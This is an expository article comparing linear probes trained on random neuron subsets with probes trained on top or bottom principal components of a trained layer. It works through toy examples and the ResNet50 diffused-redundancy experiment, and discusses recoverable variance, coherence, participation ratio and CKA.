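# Random neuron subsets versus principal-component projections as probes of what a trained layer encodes

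## Layers, units, principal components and linear probes

A neural network passes an input, such as a photograph, through a series of layers to produce an answer. Each layer outputs a list of numbers, one from each of its units (also called neurons), and this list becomes the input to the next layer. Training sets the weights that determine these numbers, and no engineer decides what each unit represents, so researchers have to work out what a layer encodes after training. A common method is to freeze the network, collect the numbers from one layer, and train a linear probe, which is a very simple classifier, to predict a label from them.

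The probe's input can be the whole layer, a few units picked at random, or a few principal components, which are weighted sums of all the units. The top components vary most from input to input, and the bottom ones hardly vary at all. Comparing the probe's accuracy on random units, top components and bottom components, as their number grows from a handful to the full layer, gives evidence of how many dimensions the layer's information takes up and how widely it is spread over the units.

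### A layer as a matrix

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* using ResNet50, an image classifier trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's thousand categories. The network's penultimate layer, the last before its output, has 2,048 units. One task was to classify the small pictures in CIFAR10 into ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and ships.

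Running n pictures through the network and writing the layer's 2,048 activations for each picture as one row gives the activation matrix X, with n rows and d = 2,048 columns. For the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR10, X contains about 100 million numbers. Each column holds one unit's activations over all the pictures. Centring then subtracts each column's average from its entries, so that each unit has mean zero.

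The covariance matrix of the centred activations is C = XᵀX / (n − 1), which is 2,048 by 2,048. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual units, and each other entry measures how much two units vary together.

### Principal components

An eigenvector of C is a direction u that multiplication by C scales without turning, so that Cu = λu, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. C has 2,048 such directions at right angles to one another, and these are the principal components. A picture's coordinate along a component is the sum of its 2,048 activations, each multiplied by the component's weight for that unit. The variance of these coordinates over the data equals the eigenvalue (Sihag, Cavallo and colleagues, 2026, *Learning with Covariance Matrices*). If the eigenvalues are sorted from largest to smallest, the first component is the direction along which the pictures differ most,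 each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to those before it, and the last are directions along which the pictures barely differ.

The eigenvalues add up to the summed variance of all the units, and the explained variance of the first k components is their share of that total, (λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d). This share often rises quickly with k. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that 30 components explained between 40 and 90 per cent of the variance in language-model activations of about 5,000 dimensions. The prompts all had the same layout, with five worked examples and a question on a topic such as antonyms or capital cities. Activations vary less when inputs are this similar, so the figure may not hold for ordinary text.

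An example with two units shows the calculation and its main weakness. Suppose each unit has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The principal components are then the sum and difference of the two units (each divided by √2), with eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1. The sum explains 95 per cent of the variance, but a label for which unit is higher depends entirely on the difference, which explains only 5 per cent. If the activations are normally distributed, a probe on the sum would do no better than chance, while a probe on the difference would be perfect.

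Principal component analysis (PCA) could not have revealed this, because it uses only the activations and not the labels. Sihag and colleagues list this separation from the later task among its limitations. Researchers usually hope that the directions of high variance are the ones that matter, but this is not always true. In some support of that hope, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) found in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar large components, which suggests that those components are not just accidents. However, *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) describes a search for the directions in six language models that best predict recordings of people's brains as they listen to speech. Between 1 and 3 per cent of the dimensions recovered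 the full predictive performance, and they did not match the directions that PCA picked out.

### What a linear probe measures

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the definition that most later work follows. A linear probe takes the activation vector h of a frozen layer and computes softmax(Wh + b). The matrix W has one row of weights per class, b holds one constant per class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For ten classes and 2,048 units, the probe has 20,490 adjustable numbers, and training changes only these. Brain researchers had already used much the same method for years. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, call probing essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, in which a linear classifier decodes from a brain scan what a person is seeing or thinking of.

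The probe's test accuracy is the share of unseen pictures for which the correct class gets the highest score. With ten equally common classes, guessing gives 10 per cent. Accuracy measures linear separability, which is how well flat boundaries divide the classes, and it leaves out any information that a linear probe cannot extract. Alain and Bengio distinguish this from the amount of information in the layer. A layer computes its output from the layer before, so it cannot contain more information about the picture than that earlier layer did. Yet in their ResNet-50 measurements the probe's error on the ImageNet classes fell from 99 per cent on the raw pixels to 31 per cent at the last block, because the classes had become more linearly separable.

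An accuracy figure on its own is also hard to interpret. In Alain and Bengio's test on handwritten digits, the layers of an untrained network already reduced a probe's error from 8 per cent to 2 per cent. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that the figure depends on the probe and its training data as well as the layer, and doesn't show whether the network uses what the probe finds. Comparing curves avoids part of this problem, because the layer, the labels and the kind of probe stay fixed and only the choice of inputs changes.

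### Three ways of keeping k numbers

Suppose the probe may have only k numbers per picture, with k somewhere between 1 and 2,048.

For random units, the experimenter keeps k of the 2,048 columns of X, drawn at random without replacement. For the top-k components, the experimenter keeps each picture's coordinates along the k directions of greatest variance, and for the bottom-k components, those along the k directions of least variance. In each case, the experimenter then trains a new probe using only these k numbers per picture.

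All three are the full-layer probe with a restriction on its weights. With a random subset, the weights on all other units are zero. In the top-k condition, every unit can have a weight, but each class's row of weights must be a linear combination of the k leading components. The bottom-k condition is the same, but with the k trailing components.

Probes with the same k can therefore use very different amounts of the layer, because a principal component generally mixes all the units. At k = 20, a probe on random units depends on only 20 of the 2,048 units, while a probe on the top 20 components depends on all of them through 20 weighted sums. Computing those sums takes another 40,960 weights, which are derived from the whole layer's activations over the whole dataset. Storing such weights can be a problem in large layers. Some layers of the Inception v3 image classifier were too large for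 Alain and Bengio to probe whole, so they trained their probes on a fixed random subset of the features. They thought a learned projection was "probably a worse idea than it sounds", because the projection matrix can take more storage than the probe. If random units nevertheless perform as well as leading components, a small part of the layer must be able to substitute for much of the rest. How well it can do so depends on the recoverable variance, which is the share of the whole layer's variance that a linear map can predict from the chosen units.

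*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gives an example of a top-k curve for the small language model Qwen3-1.7B. The model received sequences from a random process with hidden states, and the probe had to recover the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states. Accuracy rose quickly and flattened at roughly 64 to 128 components. Noisier processes, where the inference is harder, needed more components.

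### Why the curves meet at the full layer

When k = d, the random subset contains every unit, and the top-k and bottom-k sets both contain every component. The units and the components are then two coordinate systems for the same vectors, so a linear probe with enough data does equally well in either.

If we replace every activation vector h with Ah, where A is any invertible matrix, and the probe's weights W with WA⁻¹, each score stays the same because (WA⁻¹)(Ah) = Wh. The same predictions are therefore available in both coordinate systems, so the best probe is equally good in both. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper, 2020) proves this for a broad class of learning methods, provided that the fit has a single best solution and no penalty on the weights. All three curves therefore meet at the right-hand end of the plot, whatever the layer is like. They also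 meet at k = 0, where they are at chance, so we can learn about the layer only from the parts of the curves between the two ends.

Real probes often break the conditions. Many are trained with a ridge penalty on the squared size of the weights. A direction with little variance needs large weights to have any effect, and the penalty discourages large weights, so stretching or shrinking a coordinate changes the result. Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, state the invariance for a loss that may include such a penalty, but in general it holds only when the penalty is zero. Brugiapaglia and colleagues show that a ridge-penalised fit still gives the same answer after a rotation or reflection, which leaves the total squared weight unchanged. Switching from units to principal components is a change of this kind, so ridge curves also meet at k = d unless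 the experimenter rescales the components, or standardises units and components separately, before training the probe.

Scarce data is also a problem for linear probes. With at least as many units as examples, a probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, and many weight settings fit equally well. Kornblith and colleagues note that the solution then depends on the scale of the inputs. It also depends on their scale when training stops early, because gradient descent converges fastest along the directions of highest variance.

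When data are too scarce, a probe's score can fall as units are added. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained ridge-penalised probes on one layer of a language model to predict whether it was about to answer a medical question wrongly. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one (0.5 is guessing). In all four models they tried, probes on 500 random units scored higher than probes on the full layer; for BioMistral-7B the scores were 0.807 and 0.769. Performance peaked somewhere between 300 and 750 units and then fell. Adding units cannot remove information, so the fall must come from the probe, most likely from overfitting. The full-layer score in experiments like this one is therefore a reference point and should not be treated as an upper limit.

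### Compressed and distributed

A layer is compressed with respect to a task if the task's information lies in far fewer dimensions than the layer has units. It is distributed if that information is spread over many units, so that no small set of units is essential. These properties are independent, so a layer can have both, either one, or neither. A set of a hundred instrument readings can illustrate all four cases.

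- A hundred thermometers hang in one well-stirred swimming pool, and somebody wants the water temperature. The information is compressed and distributed: it has one dimension, and any thermometer will do.
- A control panel has a hundred unrelated dials, one of them the fuel gauge, and somebody wants to know how much fuel is left. The information is compressed but not distributed. It has one dimension, and ten dials picked at random will include the right one only one time in ten.
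- A block of flats has a hundred letterboxes, and somebody wants to know which of them contain post. This is neither compressed nor distributed, because there are a hundred separate facts and each sits in its own box.
- Eighty parcels have unknown weights. A clerk does a hundred weighings, each with a different random half of the parcels on the scale, and wants the weight of every parcel. The information is distributed but hardly compressed: it has eighty dimensions, yet any ten readings can go missing and the other ninety still settle all the weights.

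Adding the same row of weights to all ten classes of a probe changes none of its predictions, so a ten-class probe never depends on more than nine directions out of the 2,048. Xu and Liu's count for the class averages gives the same limit, because the differences between K class averages and the overall average span at most K − 1 dimensions. But finding the probe's nine directions requires the labels. A top-k curve is a more demanding test of whether a small number of directions chosen without the labels is also enough.

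Neuroscientists have for some time relied on neural activity being both low-dimensional and distributed over many neurons. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reviews evidence that this is true of the motor cortex, among other places, and notes that a small number of measurements is then enough for decoding.

The word "distributed" is ambiguous, because researchers also use it for codes in which every unit merely takes part. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) points this out and mentions a binary code in which four neurons represent sixteen stimuli. Every neuron helps to represent every stimulus, but removing one leaves eight indistinguishable pairs, so the code has no redundancy. Random subsets can match a full layer only where the code is redundant as well as distributed. Nanda and colleagues accordingly split their hypothesis into redundancy, meaning that part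 of the layer does as well as the whole, and diffusion, meaning that many different random parts do so. They judged diffusion by how little the accuracy changed between random draws.

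## When a random subset of units can match the leading components

A random subset contains only some of a layer's units, but it also carries information about the others because units are correlated. The amount depends on the covariance matrix C. For simple layers, a short calculation gives all three curves.

### Recoverable variance and its upper limit

A random set of k of the layer's d units holds, on average, k/d of the layer's total variance, because every unit is equally likely to be chosen. For 20 units out of 2,048, that is about 1 per cent.

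The other units are partly predictable from these. Write C_SS for the k × k block of covariances among the chosen units, and C_S for the d × k block of covariances between all the units and the chosen ones. If x_S is the vector of chosen activations, the least-squares prediction of the whole layer is C_S C_SS⁻¹ x_S. The recoverable variance is the variance of this prediction as a share of the layer's total:

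recoverable variance = tr(C_S C_SS⁻¹ C_Sᵀ) / tr C

Here tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The chosen units predict themselves perfectly, so the recoverable variance is at least their own share of the total. In the earlier two-unit layer, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, one unit holds 50 per cent of the variance. It also predicts 81 per cent (0.9²) of the other unit's variance, so it recovers 90.5 per cent of the total.

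The first principal component of that layer explains 95 per cent of the variance. In general, k units cannot recover more variance than the top k components explain. A prediction from k numbers can vary along at most k directions. Along each direction, it varies no more than the layer does, because the prediction error is uncorrelated with the prediction and can only add variance. No k perpendicular directions account for more of the layer's variance than the top k components. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, prove the same limit for predicting a layer from any set of variables, such as the known positions of objects in a picture.

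How close k units can come to this limit is an old question in numerical linear algebra. Dereziński, Khanna and Mahoney (2020), in *Improved guarantees and a multiple-descent curve for Column Subset Selection*, study how to choose k columns of a matrix whose linear combinations best reproduce all the columns. For the centred activation matrix X, the squared error is n − 1 times the unrecovered variance. They start from a known guarantee for volume sampling, which favours sets of columns that do not duplicate one another. On average, a set of k columns drawn this way leaves at most k + 1 times as much variance unrecovered as the top k components do. *Efficient volume sampling for row/column subset selection* (2010) gives a fast way to find such a set.

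At k = 20 the factor is 21, so the guarantee is useless if the top 20 components leave more than about 5 per cent of the variance unexplained. In the worst case, choosing the units more carefully does not help, because for some matrices every set of k columns does about this badly. Dereziński and colleagues prove that the factor stays constant as k grows if the eigenvalues fall steadily, in proportion to i^(−p) for some p above 1. If the eigenvalues fall in sharp steps instead, the factor can rise and fall several times as k increases, so a gap between units and components at a single k may not be typical of the layer. All these results are for carefully chosen sets, and uniform random draws need a further condition.

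### Layers of exact rank r

Random units can match the leading components most simply when the layer has low rank. Suppose that all 2,048 activations are mixtures of r = 50 factors, so that x = Af, where f holds the factors and A is a 2,048 × 50 matrix of mixing weights. Any 50 units then give 50 equations, x_S = A_S f, where x_S holds the activations of those units and A_S holds the corresponding rows of A. If A_S is invertible, the factors are f = A_S⁻¹ x_S and the whole layer is x = A A_S⁻¹ x_S.

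The mixing is generic if every choice of r units gives an invertible A_S, which happens with probability one when the weights come from a continuous random distribution. Any r units then recover the whole layer, and so do the top r components. A probe on either can make every prediction that a full-layer probe can. The bottom d − r components have no variance, so they are useless to a probe.

Talwalkar and Rostamizadeh (2010), in *Matrix Coherence and the Nyström Method*, tested this kind of recovery on matrices of similarities between data points, where the algebra is the same. They reduced six such matrices, from data that included face images, handwritten digits and proteins, to rank 100 and then sampled columns at random. For five of the six, 100 columns or slightly more reproduced the matrix exactly. They also give a rank-r matrix for which random sampling fails. It has r columns that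 each contain a single non-zero entry, all in different rows, and zeros everywhere else. A sample that misses any of those r columns loses that column's content completely.

Real layers are only approximately low rank, and A_S⁻¹ can greatly amplify noise if A_S is close to singular. More than r units may then be needed.

### Example A: one signal in every unit

In this example, each of 100 units equals a shared signal z plus its own independent noise, xᵢ = z + εᵢ, where z and each noise term have variance 1. The probe predicts z and is scored by R², the share of z's variance its predictions explain.

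The best prediction of z from k units is a multiple of their average. Averaging leaves z unchanged and reduces the noise variance to 1/k, so R² = 1/(1 + 1/k) = k/(k + 1). The covariance matrix has one eigenvalue of 101, for the component that weights all units equally, and 99 eigenvalues of 1. The first component therefore gives R² = 100/101, or about 0.99. The other 99 components are contrasts between units, in which z cancels out, so each gives an R² of zero.

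| k | R² for z from k random units | Variance that k random units recover | Variance that the top k components explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 26% | 51% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 51% | 55% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 58% | 60% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 100% | 100% |

The units are interchangeable, so every draw of the same size does equally well apart from sampling error. Ten units recover only half the variance but 91 per cent of the signal, because most of the variance they miss is noise specific to each of the other ninety units. The bottom-k curve stays at zero until k = 100, where it jumps to 0.99.

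We therefore cannot infer the recoverable variance from a probe's accuracy. Nanda and colleagues found that random units in ResNet50 closely match the top components in accuracy once the subset exceeds about 20 per cent of the layer, and they inferred that a random subset of that size roughly captures the maximum variance possible in k dimensions. This may be true of ResNet50, but it does not follow from accuracy alone. If we add ten independent units, each with variance 100, to the layer in this example, 20 random units still give an R² of about 0.95 for z, against 0.99 from the top 20 components. Yet the random units recover on average only about 25 per cent of the variance, while the top 20 components explain over 92 per cent.

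### Example B: the answer in a single unit

Now take 100 independent units. One has variance 4, one has variance 0.25 and the other 98 have variance 1. The probe has to recover the value of one particular unit.

Suppose the target is the activity of one unit in a layer of 100, and no other unit helps to predict it. A random subset then gives an R² of 1 if it includes the unit and 0 if it does not. A subset of 20 includes the unit one time in five, so the average R² is 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between draws. An experimenter who makes only a few draws can miss this variation. The chance that five subsets of 20 all leave out the unit is 0.8⁵, or about one in three, and every draw then scores zero.

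The top-k and bottom-k curves depend on which unit the probe has to recover. Because the units are uncorrelated, the first component is the unit with variance 4 and the last is the unit with variance 0.25. If the target is the variance-4 unit, the top component alone is enough to recover it, and the bottom-k curve stays at zero until k = 100. If the target is the variance-0.25 unit, the two curves swap. The average random curve is k/100 in both cases.

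If all 100 units are independent with variance 1 and the probe's target is their sum, every set of k units gives an R² of exactly k/100. The average is therefore the same as when a single unit holds the whole answer. Only the spread between draws, which is zero for the sum, distinguishes the two cases. The principal components do not help here because every direction has the same variance, so PCA returns an arbitrary rotation of the units.

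### Coherence and uniform sampling

Random sampling fails in example B because leading components lie on single units. The leverage score is a standard measure of this. *Revisiting the Nyström Method for Improved Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Gittens and Mahoney, 2013) defines a column's leverage score as the sum of its squared weights in the top k eigenvectors. For a layer, each column is a unit, and the scores of all d units add up to k. The coherence is the largest score multiplied by d/k. It is 1 if all units have equal scores and reaches its maximum of d/k if one of the top k components lies entirely on one unit.

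In example A, the first component gives every unit a weight of 0.1, so each leverage score is 0.01 and the coherence at k = 1 is 1. In example B, the first component puts all its weight on one unit, so that unit's leverage score is 1 and the coherence is 100. Gittens and Mahoney conclude that uniform sampling makes sense only when the leverage scores are even enough that no column is much more informative than the rest.

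Their results concern the Nyström method, which approximates a large symmetric matrix from a few of its columns. For the matrix C and the columns of the units in S, the approximation is C_S C_SS⁻¹ C_Sᵀ, whose trace gives the recoverable variance. Talwalkar and Rostamizadeh connected coherence to this method for matrices of exact rank r. They measured coherence by the largest entry of the eigenvectors, and the number of columns their bound requires grows with r times the square of that measure.

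Gittens (2011), *The spectral norm error of the naïve Nyström extension*, extended the result to matrices that are only approximately low-rank, for uniform sampling without replacement. Let τ be the coherence of the top k components, and let the error be the largest unrecovered variance along any single direction. With probability above 1 − δ, a sample of ℓ ≥ 8τk log(k/δ) columns leaves an error of at most λₖ₊₁(1 + 2d/ℓ). The smallest possible error with k dimensions is λₖ₊₁.

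For a layer of 2,048 units with k = 20, a best-case coherence of 1 and δ = 0.1, the formula requires 848 units. The unrecovered variance along any direction is then at most 5.8 times the 21st eigenvalue. At a coherence of 3, the formula requires more units than the layer has.

The guarantee for total variance is weaker still. The bound in Gittens and Mahoney implies that, with a probability of at least 70 per cent, the same 848 units leave at most 201 times as much variance unrecovered as the top 20 components. This is informative only if those components leave less than half a per cent of the variance unexplained. All the sampling methods did far better in their experiments, staying within a factor of about three of the best possible error with a number of columns roughly proportional to k. The theory therefore mainly helps identify the property that matters, but is a poor guide to how many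 units a particular layer needs.

### Example C: a signal beneath stronger factors

Coherence describes only how the leading components spread over the units, and the label may depend on something else. Suppose 100 units all mix the same signal z, with variance 1, and the same 20 nuisance factors, each with variance 4. Every unit adds or subtracts each factor, and the sign patterns of different factors across the units are orthogonal. Each unit also has independent noise of variance 1.

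The covariance matrix has 20 eigenvalues of 401 for the nuisance factors, one of 101 for the signal and 79 of 1 for the noise. The top 20 components explain 98 per cent of the variance but predict z with an R² of zero. Adding the 21st component raises the R² to 0.99. Counting from the smallest eigenvalue, the first 79 components contain only noise and the 80th is the signal, so the bottom-k curve jumps at k = 80.

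Random subsets of units can predict z well, even though a single unit gives an R² of only 0.01 because z accounts for 1/82 of its variance. With more units, a probe can combine them so that the nuisance factors largely cancel. On average, R² is about 0.2 from 10 units, 0.6 from 20 and 0.9 from 30. With 20 units, the results vary widely between draws because some sets let the probe cancel the nuisance factors much better than others. Without the noise, a probe could recover z exactly from 21 units with an invertible mixing matrix.

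At k = 20, random units clearly beat the top components, although they cannot recover more variance. The top 20 components have the ideal coherence of 1, so an experimenter who checked only explained variance and coherence would see nothing wrong.

Training partly determines how often real layers look like this. Kutluozen and colleagues trained small networks to report two hidden numbers through a linear readout. With a strong penalty on the size of the weights, the two numbers accounted for 99 per cent of the variance of a 1,024-unit layer. Without the penalty they accounted for 78 per cent, though a probe recovered them perfectly in both cases. The penalty probably raises the loss when the answer is left in a low-variance direction.

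Large pretrained networks have no such pressure towards any particular label. Kutluozen and colleagues also probed DINOv3, an image model that learns without labels, for the two position coordinates of each of six objects in cartoon scenes. The probe's average R² was 0.88, but the twelve coordinates accounted for only 18 per cent of the layer's variance. Most of the variance was therefore a nuisance for this task, as in example C. But in one of the two drawing styles, the top 17 of the 768 components contained 90 per cent of the variance that the coordinates could predict, so not all of the nuisance variance ranked above the signal.

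### The participation ratio

Researchers often summarise a layer's eigenvalues in one number, the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes the participation ratio as a soft count of the non-zero eigenvalues. If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is D. Adding a tiny eigenvalue hardly changes the ratio but raises the rank by one. Eigenvalues of 4, 2, 1 and 1 give 8²/22, or about 2.9. The two-unit layer with eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1 has a ratio of 4/3.62, or about 1.1, so it is almost one-dimensional by this measure.

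The participation ratio gives little weight to a long tail of small eigenvalues. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) contrasts it with effective rank, an entropy-based measure that is more sensitive to the tail. Chun and colleagues cite a finding that a number of top components equal to the ratio typically explains 70 to 80 per cent of the variance. But the layer in example A has a ratio of 3.9, and its top four components explain only 52 per cent.

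Small samples also bias the ratio downwards. Chun and colleagues show that for P inputs and Q units, sampled at random from much larger populations, 1/estimate ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true value. If the experimenter uses every unit in the layer, the 1/Q term drops out. With 200 inputs, a layer with a true ratio of 100 then appears to have a ratio of about 67.

Even an exact participation ratio depends only on the eigenvalues, not on the task. The layer in example B has a ratio of 92 whether the target is the unit found by the first component or the one found by the last. In example C, removing the signal from the layer entirely would lower the ratio only from 20.8 to 20.4.

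In trained networks, too, participation ratios can differ widely with almost no difference in probe performance. Kutluozen and colleagues probed two image models, DINOv3 and CLIP, for the factors behind computer-generated pictures of simple 3D shapes, and compared them with untrained copies. The participation ratios were 8.7 and 16.6 for the trained models and 3.8 and 2.3 for the untrained ones. The probe's R² was 0.96 or 0.97 for all four.

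One remedy is to apply the formula only to variance relevant to the target. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) does this for two groups of neurons, using the eigenvalues of the activity that one group predicts in the other. This gives the effective number of dimensions of the prediction, which can be close to two even when the fitted model formally has ten.

### What each structure predicts

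The table gives the curves that each kind of layer should produce when the probe has ample data and no ridge penalty. Scores are R² for the target.

| Structure of the layer | Random units | Top-k components | Bottom-k components | Scatter between random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rank r, generic mixing | Full-layer score by k = r | Full-layer score by k = r | Zero up to k = d − r, then rises | None from k = r |
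| A: one signal in all 100 units | k/(k + 1) | 0.99 at k = 1 | Zero until k = 100 | None |
| B: one independent unit, highest variance | k/100 on average | 1 at k = 1 | Zero until k = 100 | Very wide: each draw scores 0 or 1 |
| B: one independent unit, lowest variance | k/100 on average | Zero until k = 100 | 1 at k = 1 | Very wide: each draw scores 0 or 1 |
| Sum of 100 independent units of equal variance | k/100 | About k/100, in arbitrary directions | About k/100, in arbitrary directions | None |
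| C: shared signal beneath 20 stronger factors | About 0.2 at k = 10, 0.6 at 20, 0.9 at 30 | Zero up to k = 20, then 0.99 | Zero up to k = 79, then 0.99 | Wide near k = 20, narrow well above it |

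## The ResNet50 experiment that compared random units with top and bottom components

Nanda and colleagues measured all three curves on the same layer in 2023, and nobody appears to have published a full replication since. Their main model, ResNet50, dates from 2015, so the results come from an older kind of network than the large models now in use.

### Networks, tasks and probes

Nanda and colleagues used networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs, including transformers as well as convolutional networks like ResNet50. They froze the networks and trained linear probes on the penultimate layer for new tasks. Besides CIFAR10, these were CIFAR100 (small pictures in 100 classes), Flowers (photographs of 102 kinds of flower) and Pets (37 breeds of cat and dog).

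For each subset size, the experiment used five random sets of units, with a separate probe trained on each. Five draws show the typical scatter but can miss rare failures. If one subset in ten did badly, five draws would include none of the bad ones 59 per cent of the time.

### How the three curves compare

Probes on random units of the ResNet50 layer are less accurate than probes on the same number of top components when they use fewer than about 20 per cent of the layer's units, or 410 units. Above that size, the two accuracies are close. On CIFAR10, a random 20 per cent of the units gives an accuracy within 5 per cent of the full layer's. Probes on the bottom components are much less accurate than either, though the probes' training may have widened this gap.

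These curves look most like those of the low-rank layer or example A. The leading components contain most of what the probe needs, and every part of the layer contains a mixture of them. The curves don't fit example B, where one unit holds the answer and the random curve rises in proportion to k, or example C, where stronger factors keep the signal out of the top components and random units overtake those components.

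The two ResNet50 curves converged only at about 410 units, though, which is surprisingly many given that a ten-class probe uses at most nine directions. This could be due to noise specific to each unit, as in example A, or to a few hundred nuisance factors that the probe has to cancel.

### The diffused-redundancy measure

To compare layers and tasks, Nanda and colleagues turned the random curve into a single number. Choose a tolerance δ, such as 0.9, and let k_δ be the smallest number of random units whose average accuracy reaches δ times the full layer's accuracy. For a layer of d units,

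diffused redundancy = 1 − k_δ / d

The score is the share of units that an experimenter can drop at random while staying within the tolerance. At δ = 0.9, ResNet50 scores 0.90 for CIFAR10 and 0.20 for Flowers. A probe therefore needs about 205 of the layer's 2,048 units for CIFAR10 and about 1,638 for Flowers, eight times as many.

Applying the formula to the artificial layers of the previous section, with R² in place of accuracy, shows what it can and cannot distinguish.

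| Layer and target | Units needed at δ = 0.9 | Diffused redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR10 | about 205 of 2,048 | 0.90 |
| ResNet50, Flowers | about 1,638 of 2,048 | 0.20 |
| Example A: one signal in every unit | 9 of 100 | 0.91 |
| Example C: signal beneath 20 stronger factors | about 30 of 100 | about 0.7 |
| Sum of 100 independent units | 90 of 100 | 0.10 |
| Example B: one independent unit | 90 of 100 | 0.10 |

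The last two rows have the same score because the measure averages over draws, so the score should be reported with the scatter across draws. The score also depends heavily on δ. In example A, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the number of units needed from 9 to 50 and lowers the score from 0.91 to 0.50. The formula uses only the random curve, so it doesn't measure how well the top components would have done with the same k.

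The low score for Flowers has several possible causes. With 102 classes, the probe may need up to 101 directions instead of nine. ImageNet has many categories for dog breeds but hardly any for flowers, so training put little pressure on ResNet50 to spread the differences between flower species over many units. The standard Flowers training set also has only 1,020 pictures, ten per class, which is fewer than the number of units in the layer, so the score may partly reflect a shortage of data for training the probe. Whatever the cause, how redundant a layer is depends on the task.

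### What changed the redundancy

Nanda and colleagues found that a layer's redundancy depends largely on the training loss and the pretraining data. Adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to mislead the network, made ResNet50 more redundant. Redundancy also differed between models pretrained on the usual 1,000 ImageNet categories and models pretrained on ImageNet21k, which has about 21,000.

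Narrowing the penultimate layer, in the extreme case to eight units for a ten-class task, reduced the redundancy. We would expect this if the network first uses its units for features that the task needs and duplicates those features only when units are left over.

More surprisingly, dropout and DeCov, two other changes to training, made no clear difference. We might expect dropout to add redundancy, because it switches off random units during training and the network has to cope without them. DeCov penalises covariances between units, so we might expect it to remove redundancy.

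The effect could hardly have survived if DeCov had removed all the correlations between units, so the penalty probably left much of the correlation in place. With uncorrelated units, a probe on k of the layer's d units, chosen at random, gets on average k/d times the full-layer R². Suppose a two-class task has a full-layer R² of 0.9, which corresponds to an accuracy of 99.9 per cent if the probe's scores are normally distributed within each class. A random fifth of the units would then have an average R² of 0.18, which corresponds to an accuracy of only 68 per cent. The penalty may also have reduced the correlations more on the pretraining pictures than on those of the new task.

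Nanda and colleagues also examined a ResNet50 trained by Matryoshka representation learning. This method applies the training loss to nested sets of units (the first 8, the first 16, and so on up to the whole layer) so that users can shorten the layer by keeping only its first units. A unit's position therefore matters, because the first eight units are trained to classify pictures as well as possible on their own. A random draw of 205 units contains on average 0.8 of those eight. Testing random subsets can therefore underestimate what a small part of this layer can do, so a comparison should also include its first k units.

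### Uneven losses across classes

Average accuracy can hide large losses in particular classes. If ten classes are equally common, an average loss of five percentage points could mean that nine classes lost nothing and the tenth lost 50 points. Nanda and colleagues checked for this with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when every class has the same accuracy and rises as the accuracies become more unequal. They found that dropping units made accuracy less even across classes, so units that seemed redundant for the task as a whole were not equally redundant for every class.

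This matters to anyone who wants to save computation by keeping only part of a layer. It also makes the curves harder to interpret, because a task may look highly distributed when most of its classes are, even if one class depends on features that few units carry. Plotting a separate curve for each class would reveal this.

### How similar random subsets are to each other

Probe accuracy concerns one set of labels at a time. To compare subsets without labels, Nanda and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that Kornblith and colleagues introduced for neural networks. Let X and Y be the centred activation matrices of two sets of units for the same pictures. Linear CKA is

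CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 if one set of activations is a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the other, and 0 if no unit in one set correlates with any unit in the other.

In the adversarially trained ResNet50, two random subsets, each with 10 per cent of the units, had a CKA of about 0.8. Two such subsets share about 20 of their 205 units. If all the units were independent and had equal variance, this overlap would give a score of only about 0.1, so the subsets are much more similar than their shared units alone would make them.

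But two subsets can have a CKA of 0.8 even when one can reproduce much less than 80 per cent of the other. In example A, every unit is the shared signal plus its own noise. Each unit has a variance of 2 and any two units have a covariance of 1, so two separate sets of ten units have a CKA of 100/130, or 0.77. A linear map from one set predicts only 45 per cent of the variance of the other, because it cannot predict the noise in the other set's units.

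The score is high because CKA gives extra weight to directions of high variance. Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA sums over pairs of principal components, one from each set, and weights each pair by the product of the two eigenvalues. A component with ten times the variance of another can count a hundred times as much. In example A, the first component of the full layer accounts for 51 per cent of the variance but 99 per cent of the sum of squared eigenvalues.

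This weighting is useful for matching layers between networks, which was Kornblith and colleagues' purpose. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer network from different random starting weights and tried to find each layer's counterpart in the other copies. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3 per cent of the time, and linear regression only 45.4 per cent. But regression is a more direct way to judge how much of a layer a subset retains, because its R² for predicting every unit in the layer from the subset is the recoverable variance.

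### Whether equal accuracy means equal variance

As the previous section showed, accuracy alone cannot support the inference by Nanda and colleagues that large random subsets capture nearly the maximum variance possible in k dimensions. The matching curves for ResNet50 show only that a linear probe gets about as much information about the labels from random units as from top components. They don't show whether the random units also capture almost as much variance.

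The CIFAR10 result is weak evidence on this question because both curves are near their ceiling at 410 units, where extra variance makes little difference to accuracy. The random curve is within 5 per cent of the full-layer accuracy, and the top-k curve is close to it.

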